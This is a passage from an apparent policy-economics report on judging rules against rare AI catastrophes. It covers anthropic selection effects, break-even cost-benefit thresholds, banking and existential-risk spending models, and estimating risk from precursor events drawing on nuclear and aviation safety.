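In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a disaster has a probability of 0.5 of occurring in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the disaster would strike 500, and observers would survive on 50 of those. Observers would also remain on the 500 planets that escaped, so only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9 percent, would have the disaster in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

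Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They also criticize the argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic cosmic rays. If such collisions could destroy the planet, observers would find themselves only on planets that had been lucky. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom try to avoid this weakness by using the Earth's relatively late formation, which would be surprising if planets were often destroyed early. Ćirković and colleagues report that this limits the rate of one such catastrophe, a collapse of the vacuum anywhere in the Milky Way, to less than one in a billion per year.

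Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the correction is a mistake. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel.

Suppose there are 100,000 planets where the disaster has a 1-in-2 chance of striking in each period and 100,000 where the chance is 1 in 11. Life survives each disaster with probability 0.1, as before. After eleven periods, observers on about 3,855 of the safer planets and 54 of the more dangerous ones will find exactly one past disaster. An observer with that record is therefore almost certainly (98.6 percent) on a safer planet, where the true rate matches the observed one. Multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 would give the wrong answer, because that factor is based on what survivors would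 probably see if the true rate were 1 in 2, and observers have to infer the true rate from what they see.

Thomas expects the part of his argument about how people should reason about probabilities when they don't yet know which observer they are to remain controversial. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin defends the anthropic shadow against a related objection, that observers are unlikely to be in a world where the effect is strong. He replies that every habitable planet has some baseline level of the effect.

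The dispute matters little for a ten-year study of an AI rule. A $10 trillion catastrophe would probably leave billions of people alive to record it, so the issue arises only for extinction or something close to it. Even for extinction, ten years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the risk if Thomas is right, just as they are for any other risk, and even weaker evidence if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

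### Breakthroughs that a rule prevents

Opponents of a rule can apply much of this reasoning to its costs. The most valuable discoveries are also rare. *Dark Speculation* describes frontier AI as promising extraordinary benefits as well as unprecedented harms, many of which nobody has imagined yet. Losing Levine's life-saving drug would barely change an average over ordinary firms. There may also be no useful control group, because a drug invented in one region can save lives in the other.

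The venture funding data are at least consistent with this worry. When Jia and colleagues capped the largest weekly totals, about three-quarters of their estimated funding loss disappeared. Capping makes an estimate steadier, but *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* warns that it also discards information about the mean. Funding is only a rough guide to an innovation's value to society, which could be more or less skewed than funding.

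If the value of ventures followed the invented power law above, the best one in a thousand would produce 53 percent of the total value. In the earlier invented table, a rule prevented 150 deals, and there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of them was among the best one in a thousand. A study that counts deals would find the same loss whether or not the 150 included one of these.

The missing cost could be large. Suppose the $5 billion in the invented example covered only ordinary ventures, and the rule also lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion breakthrough from 5 to 4 percent. That would add $10 billion a year in expected cost and triple C. A study would need about 6,700 jurisdiction-years in each group to detect that drop with 80 percent power. SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, but the missing cost could still be large because they may be among the most likely to produce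 a breakthrough.

This is a good reply, and supporters of a rule should accept that a low estimate of C from ordinary firms could be badly wrong. But the missing costs and the missing benefits don't necessarily cancel, since nothing makes them equal. If a rule prevents a discovery, another company may make it a few years later, so the loss is often a delay, although people who die in the meantime won't benefit. Economists can also study how earlier rules affected the invention of important drugs or machines, but they have no comparable history of AI catastrophes.

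### What a null result means

Suppose somebody compared 100 regulated countries with 100 unregulated ones for ten years, found no statistically significant difference in catastrophes (a null result) and concluded that the rule did not work. With the invented figures of 0.5 and 0.45 percent, and even assuming that disasters strike each country independently, the study would have about a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference whether or not the rule worked. The null result was almost certain either way, so it is no evidence against the rule. For the same reason, ten years without a catastrophe under a rule are no evidence that it worked.

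An estimate of what the rule costs ordinary firms is still useful. It gives a government part of C, to which the government has to add some allowance for lost breakthroughs. If a good study halves the estimate of C, the rule needs to prevent only half as much expected loss to be worth having.

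## Calculating how much risk a rule must remove to justify its cost

A government that cannot measure how much a rule would reduce the risk of disaster can still use break-even analysis to calculate how large the reduction must be for the rule's expected benefit to equal its cost. It can then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible, which is often easier than estimating the actual reduction.

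### The break-even condition

In the invented example, the rule's expected net benefit per year is r × p × L − C. The rule breaks even when that equals zero:

p × r × L = C

Dividing both sides by L gives:

p × r = C / L

The rule lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by p × r. With the invented cost of $5 billion and loss of $10 trillion, this reduction must be at least 0.05 percentage points to justify the rule's cost. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk (r = 10 percent), p must be at least 0.5 percent. Even a rule that removes all the risk (r = 100 percent) is not worth this cost if p is below 0.05 percent.

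The table shows how the threshold moves. All of its numbers are invented.

| Yearly cost (C) | Loss (L) | Reduction needed per year | Lowest p if r = 1% | Lowest p if r = 10% | Lowest p if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $10 trillion | 0.005 points (1 in 20,000) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| $5 billion | $10 trillion | 0.05 points (1 in 2,000) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $15 billion | $10 trillion | 0.15 points (1 in 667) | 15% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
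| $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 points (1 in 200) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| $5 billion | $100 trillion | 0.005 points (1 in 20,000) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The third row is the earlier case in which lost breakthroughs tripled the cost. A tenfold error in L changes the threshold by the same factor as a tenfold error in C, so a precise cost study helps less when estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 100.

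A rule may also reduce the risk of several kinds of disaster, and then the benefits add up. If the invented rule also cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, that reduction is worth $0.5 billion a year. Reducing the risk of the larger catastrophe then has to justify only the remaining $4.5 billion of the rule's yearly cost, which lowers the threshold to 0.045 percentage points.

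The threshold also depends on timing, because economists discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. If the government pays $5 billion now to reduce a risk ten years from now, a discount rate of 7 percent lowers the present value of the $10 trillion loss to about $5.1 trillion and raises the threshold to almost 0.1 percentage points.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

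American federal agencies have to analyze the costs and benefits of their major rules, using guidance in Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The original 2003 version is in force. OMB issued a revision in November 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the withdrawal to January. He was one of the revision's peer reviewers and still thinks a revision is warranted.

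The 2003 circular recommends a "threshold" or break-even analysis when a rule has important effects that the agency can't quantify. The agency asks how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method as a way for analysts to help with such decisions, though the President and his appointees make the final choice.

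The change of version affects how much risk of a distant disaster a rule must remove to justify its cost. The 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 revision used 2 percent by default. A $10 trillion loss ten years away counts as $8.2 trillion today at 2 percent, compared with $5.1 trillion at 7 percent.

Passing a break-even test may no longer be enough. A presidential order from January 2025 requires agencies to offset the cost of each new rule by repealing old ones. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the order effectively replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. An agency issuing the invented rule would have to find $5 billion a year in savings elsewhere, even if the rule prevented expected losses ten times as large. The order exempts rules on national and homeland security, which might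 include a rule against AI catastrophes. Neither the order nor the circular binds Congress or the states, so California could enact SB 53 without passing either test.

The Department of Homeland Security has often used break-even analysis because it cannot predict how many terrorist attacks would happen without its rules. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, researchers at the think tank RAND, applied the method to a proposal that travelers show a passport or similar document at US land borders. They used an insurance industry model to estimate the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7–5.2 billion a year. The rule therefore had to prevent 7 to 13 percent of that loss to cover its cost. If the true loss was half as large, the rule would have to prevent 14 to 26 percent of it.

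The calculation narrowed the question but gave no evidence that checking documents prevents even 7 percent of the losses from terrorism. An official still had to judge whether 7 percent was realistic, given that some attackers already live in the country or hold valid passports.

### A precedent from banking

Banking regulators have weighed a steady loss of output against a lower risk of rare disasters, with much better data than is available for AI. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, assessed the effects of requiring banks to hold more capital. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but it also tends to make loans more expensive, which reduces investment.

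The Committee's median estimate was that raising banks' ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by one percentage point lowers a country's yearly output by 0.09 percent. It also found that countries had suffered a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, a yearly probability of 4 to 5 percent. The median estimate of the loss from a crisis was 63 percent of one year's output, spread over many years.

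With C at 0.09 percent of output and L at 63 percent, an extra point of capital breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.14 percentage points. The Committee's models implied that raising the capital ratio from 7 to 8 percent would lower that probability from 4.6 to 3.0 percent, which is 11 times the reduction needed. Each further point had a smaller effect, and above roughly 13 percent, another point lowered the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to break even. A break-even calculation can therefore help regulators decide how strict a rule should be, as well as whether to have one.

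The answer depends heavily on the loss, L. The Committee's estimates ranged from 19 percent of a year's output, if the economy fully recovers, to 158 percent, if the damage is large and permanent. Later studies disagreed about the best level of capital. Bank of England economists put it at 10 to 14 percent in 2015, partly because new procedures for winding up failed banks should make crises less damaging. Federal Reserve economists estimated 13 to 26 percent in 2017. The Committee reviewed this literature in 2019 and concluded that the best level was probably similar to its original estimate or higher.

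The precedent shows that a regulator can accept a measurable loss of output in exchange for fewer disasters and defend the decision with numbers. But the Committee could draw on dozens of past crises to estimate how often they happen, what they cost and how they relate to bank capital, whereas estimates of p and r for AI have to come from other kinds of evidence.

### Jones's calculation for existential risk

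In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried a similar calculation without any past disasters to count. He asks what share of national income people should give up to make human extinction from AI less likely. Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. Platypus Economics reports that he wrote this paper and his 2024 paper on the same subject before the move.

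He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use values close to that. Airbags easily pass a benefit-cost test at that value. Platypus Economics estimates that they cost Americans $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life saved.

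At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spend 5 to 10 percent of income every year to avoid it. That would be the right amount only if the spending removed the whole risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how well spending works:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

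Here δ(x) is the risk of extinction when society spends x, and δ₀ is the risk when it spends nothing. φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is a one-time risk of 1 percent that arrives after ten years, and φ is a half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

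The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so this policy would cost about $4.9 trillion a year. The invented rule costs roughly a thousandth as much.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
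|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These shares depend on his ranges, so they are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile. For instance, he assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely.

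The best amount to spend is zero in runs where even the first dollar would not break even. Jones approximates this test by multiplying the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The first dollar is worth spending if the product is above 1, and in the baseline it is 3. If spending worked a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero. Jones has no data on how well such spending works, so the result depends on the effectiveness he assumed.

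A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the same point about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter adds that people trying to reduce AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it, and worries that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. Jones's ranges exclude that possibility because spending in his model can never raise the risk.

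### What the economists who discussed the paper objected to

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life is the right measure, because governments spend far less than it implies on defending against asteroids, which also threaten everyone. She estimates that $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defense lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. On average, that saves about 4,000 American lives at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones's method implies.

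Chevalier's cost per life is probably too low. About two-fifths of the risk in her calculation comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but she counts each one that hits the United States as if it killed all 340 million residents. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, which is still far below $7.5 million.

Low spending on asteroid defense does not show how bad people think extinction would be. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, but also that they may struggle to judge very small probabilities. A 2023 survey found that only 9 percent of American adults opposed asteroid defense by NASA. Her other explanation is free-riding. A country that pays to prevent a global disaster receives only part of the benefit, so each country prefers that others pay. Other countries might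 also respond to American limits on AI by taking more risks themselves, which would make r smaller than it looks if we consider only the United States.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites on the size of the risk, since the wording of such questions can influence the answers. He also asks whether anyone can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect that pace, but in Jones's model the only cost of safety is the consumption people give up to pay for it.

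### A case from standard benefit-cost analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply US agencies' ordinary cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

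With a world population below 9 billion, that reduction saves an average of about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on valuing future generations.

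The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. A break-even calculation doesn't rely on that judgement. The package covers its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points over the decade, which is about 3 percent of their estimated 1.85 percent risk. A skeptic can then dispute the 3 percent and the 1.85 percent separately.

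Their case also offers little evidence about rules for AI developers. Most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance. That research would pay for itself if it lowered the risk over the decade by about 1 in 65,000, but this calculation includes no cost for slower AI development.

They offer one calculation based on observed events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have happened about once a century, a yearly probability of about 1 percent. Lowering that probability by a fifth is therefore worth $32 billion a year. The probability (p) and the loss (L) both come from history, and only the fractional reduction in risk (r) is uncertain.

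### The cost of delay

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will develop AI anyway. A rule that slows development has the further cost of delaying economic growth and medical progress. The legal scholar John McGinnis considers this cost decisive. Jones's paper *The AI Dilemma* (2024) provides a way to calculate it.

Lashkari's slides set out the simplest version of that model, in which society decides how many years to keep using a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10 percent divided by 1 percent is 10. Today a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and the ratio rises.

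How quickly the ratio rises depends on how much people value extra consumption when they are already rich. Under log utility, where each 10 percent increase in consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are about 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones's 2025 paper assumes that the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, so the ratio reaches 10 after only about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

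Results therefore differ greatly among models of this type. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a summary of a similar model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that in some cases people would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

Medical progress strengthens the argument for speed, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it ends aging and disease. Superintelligence then raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

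That comparison is between superintelligence now and never, but most rules would only delay it. Safety research may lower the risk during a delay, but about 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. So, on these assumptions, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models also include factors such as discounting and quality of life. In many of them, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

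This is a serious argument against long pauses, at least for someone who expects AI to end aging. But nobody has observed a 1,400-year life or an AI catastrophe, so the estimated benefit is at least as speculative as the estimated loss. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. A rule that requires tests and audits might delay a model by weeks rather than years. It could even speed up progress by preventing an accident that would have led governments to impose much harsher limits.

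Even a short delay can be expensive. Suppose the yearly value of AI grows by $600 billion every year, which is another invented figure. A rule that keeps the technology permanently one month behind then costs $50 billion a year. If the invented $5 billion did not include this cost, the true C would be $55 billion, and the rule would have to lower the yearly risk by 0.55 percentage points instead of 0.05.

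### How a break-even result can mislead

An analyst can make almost any rule pass or fail by choosing L. If L is $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53, the invented rule would have to prevent five incidents a year. If the catastrophe is extinction and each of 340 million American lives counts as $10 million, L is $3,400 trillion and the rule would have to reduce the annual probability of extinction by 1 in 680,000. With Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, the required reduction is 1 in 51,000. If L also includes everyone who might live in the future, the required reduction is so close to zero that almost any cost seems justified. Shulman and Thornley reject that approach for democratic governments because it would impose extreme burdens on people alive today.

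An analyst should also describe a specific disaster first, then use the probability and the loss for that disaster. Suppose an incident that meets SB 53's definition has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, but a $10 trillion catastrophe has only a 0.01 percent chance. The catastrophe then contributes an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst could easily multiply the $10 trillion by the 1 percent instead and get $100 billion a year.

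People may also neglect to examine r when the threshold is small, because it sounds easy to meet. If p is 0.1 percent, a rule has to remove half of the risk to achieve a reduction of 1 in 2,000. The value of r also has to include only the reduction that the rule adds. If California already makes developers run a test that removes a tenth of the risk, a federal rule requiring the same test has an r of zero.

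The harm from delay is easiest to overlook when analysts measure it in money and the rule's supporters count lives. At $10 million per life, the hypothetical $10 trillion loss equals a million deaths, so a rule that lowers the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points saves 500 lives a year on average. About 5 million people die worldwide every month. If AI will eventually prevent just 1 percent of those deaths, a single one-month delay means 50,000 more deaths, as many as the rule prevents in a century. But if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the same reduction in risk saves an average of 4 million lives a year, 80 times the number lost to the delay.

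## Estimating disaster risk from precursor events

A government that has done a break-even calculation still has to estimate p, the yearly probability of a catastrophe. When disasters are too rare to count, engineers instead count precursor events, which complete part of a path to disaster. They then estimate each event's escalation probability, the probability that it would have become a catastrophe. US nuclear regulators pioneered this method, and their records show its uses and its failures.

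### How nuclear regulators analyze a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. The disaster it concerns is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. The law requires plants to report events such as the failure of a safety system. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor checks each report against a list of criteria and discards about 85 percent of them. NRC's analysts review the rest, often with a quick calculation based on pessimistic assumptions, and analyze in detail any they cannot rule out. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports for 2024, of which 24 reached the analysts and nine proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding.

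The detailed analysis uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the failure probabilities along a path gives that path's probability.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water. The emergency pumps fail 1 time in 1,000, and when they do, the operators fail to cool the reactor another way 1 time in 20. The probability of core damage after the loss of water is then 1 in 20,000. If the emergency pumps had also failed in the real event, the analyst would set the probability of pump failure to 1, and the probability of core damage would rise to 1 in 20.

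When a safeguard is broken but nothing else goes wrong, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If the emergency pumps were out of order for a month, and the normal water supply fails once every ten years, the chance of needing the pumps that month was about 1 in 120. Multiplying that by 1 in 20 gives about 1 in 2,400.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage given that event is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

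These probabilities depend on which facts the analyst holds fixed. When a hurricane cut off outside power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1979, the reactor was already shut down and in little danger. The analysts assumed a 75 percent chance that the same event could have happened with the reactor running, and calculated a probability of 3 in 1,000. A 1997 loss of power at the Pilgrim plant, which was also shut down, did not qualify as a precursor. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) explains that Pilgrim's operating rules prevented it from starting up with a main transformer out of service, so the event could not have happened with the reactor running.

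### Adding up the precursors

The NRC calculates a yearly figure for the whole industry by adding up the probabilities of all the precursors in a year and dividing by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Travers reports that this figure averaged 1.3 in 100,000 from 1992 to 1997.

A few precursors usually account for most of the total risk. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of it, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of risk.

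The sum can also count the same path to disaster twice. In the invented reactor, core damage requires both the normal water supply and the emergency pumps to fail. The sum counts that path once when the water supply fails while the pumps work, and again when the pumps are broken while the water supply works. Travers lists double counting among the reasons the index can overstate the frequency of core damage.

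A precursor estimate can also understate the risk, because an event tree contains only the paths that somebody thought of. About 15 percent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved starting events or conditions that the plants' own risk studies did not specifically include. The NRC's models did not all cover earthquakes until December 2017, and most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to assess separately.

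NRC once compared the index with the core damage frequencies that plants calculated from their own models. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) drops the comparison because it was "widely deemed to be inappropriate", and uses the index to track changes over time. A government that used precursors to estimate p, an absolute probability, would be relying on the method for more than NRC now does.

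### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the flow of water to one of its steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rising, wrongly concluded that the system was full, and cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

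Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open in another reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor had been running at almost full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. He also recommended clearer instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them to its customers by the time of the accident.

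The NRC later put the escalation probability of the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000. Its list includes events from the same years that it rated much higher, such as a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, which it put at 3 in 10. So the precursor that most closely matched the accident did not have the highest rating. The Davis-Besse event was useful mainly because it showed a mistake that other operators could make.

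### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a reporting system for spreading such descriptions. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

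The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the contents. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

People therefore report mistakes that they might otherwise hide, but nobody knows what fraction they report. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often a problem occurs. The NRC can estimate the true rate more closely because reporting is mandatory and its inspectors work permanently at every plant. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) calls compliance "virtually absolute". In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) draws on aviation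 and nuclear power to propose that frontier developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours.

### The formula and the invented example

For one kind of precursor, the calculation is:

yearly risk ≈ precursors per year × escalation probability

If there are several kinds of precursor event, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results. The formula approximates the risk well when the risk is small.

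Suppose the government in the invented example observes four precursors a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming the $10 trillion catastrophe. The yearly risk, p, is then about 0.4 percent. A rule that removes a tenth of that risk prevents an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which is less than the rule's $5 billion cost.

The next year, eight precursors occur and no disaster. Bayesian updating combines the earlier estimate with the new evidence and weights each by how much data it represents. If the estimate of four a year came from three years of records, the government has now seen 20 precursors in four years, so the new estimate is five a year.

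The escalation probability also changes. Suppose the government treats its original estimate as equivalent to having seen one disaster in 1,000 precursors. Eight more precursors without a disaster make that one in 1,008. The new yearly risk is 5 × 1/1,008, or just under 0.5 percent, which is about a quarter higher than before, even though no disaster happened that year. Statisticians would call the two starting estimates a gamma prior for the rate and a beta prior for the escalation probability.

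The size of the increase depends on how long the earlier record was. All of these figures are invented.

| Earlier record | Updated precursors per year | Updated yearly risk | Expected loss prevented if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, 4 precursors | 6.0 | 0.60% | $6.0 billion |
| 3 years, 12 precursors | 5.0 | 0.50% | $5.0 billion |
| 10 years, 40 precursors | 4.4 | 0.43% | $4.3 billion |

The rule now passes with the shortest record, fails with the longest and almost exactly breaks even in between. But these differences are much smaller than the uncertainty about the escalation probability. Under the same starting assumption, the escalation probability has a 90 percent chance of lying between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 340. At five precursors a year, this range implies a yearly risk of 0.03 to 1.5 percent.

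Waiting for more precursors would hardly help. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 precursors without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the escalation probability is below 1 in 1,000. Collecting that many would take about 750 years at four a year.

Near-meltdowns are too rare for nuclear analysts to count how often they escalate, so analysts break the escalation probability into parts they can estimate separately. For example, operators can start an emergency pump thousands of times and count how often it fails. The method is therefore strongest where people know the steps between precursor and disaster and can test the safeguard at each one.

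### When better detection raises the count

Developers in the invented example may have recorded eight precursors because better monitoring caught events that they used to miss, not because the danger increased. If the newly noticed events are as serious as the others, the true rate may have been eight all along, and the earlier estimate of 0.4 percent was too low. If they are minor, with an escalation probability of perhaps 1 in 100,000, they add almost nothing to the risk.

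A change in the definition of a precursor can have a similar effect. Sattison reports 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, a drop that seems to come mostly from such a change. In 1987, NRC began to separate out events below 1 in a million, and only 33 of that year's precursors were above that threshold. Because the criteria and models changed so often, Sattison advises against using the reports to judge the overall trend in risk.

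The number of precursors can rise while the risk falls. Analysts found 169 precursors in the 11 years from 1969 to 1979 and 58 in the next two years, when more reactors were operating. Over the same periods, their estimate of the frequency of core damage fell from 23 to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added safeguards and fewer linked failures.

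An analyst should suspect that better detection explains an increase in recorded precursors if the increase begins when reporting rules or monitoring change and consists mostly of minor events. The same caution applies to anyone who uses precursor counts to judge whether a rule works.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single weakness disables several safeguards at once.

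Suppose the invented 1-in-1,000 escalation probability came from three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, the probability that all three fail is about 1 in 93. With four precursors a year, the yearly risk is then about 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

NRC's list of significant precursors contains many such cases. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into the water supply and clogged the strainers of the emergency pumps, including the one with a separate power source. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, two breakers, either of which should have been able to shut down the reactor, stuck for the same mechanical reason, and an operator had to shut it down by hand. The worst case was at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, where an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to some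 cables. One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and NRC put the probability of core damage at 4 in 10.

In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Safeguards may fail together if they share a supplier, a design, a power source, a location or a maintenance crew. Another warning sign is that inspectors find the same fault in more than one of them. In 2017, two power supplies failed in one of the emergency generators at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. Most of the risk that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated came from the possibility that the power supplies in the other generators would fail for the same reason.

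### Why minor injuries are a poor guide to disasters

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would prevent the serious ones at the top.

The safety engineer Fred Manuele has criticized this conclusion. He points out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratios because the original records are lost, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, giving factory workers better shoes can reduce injuries without making the chemical tanks less likely to explode.

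BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

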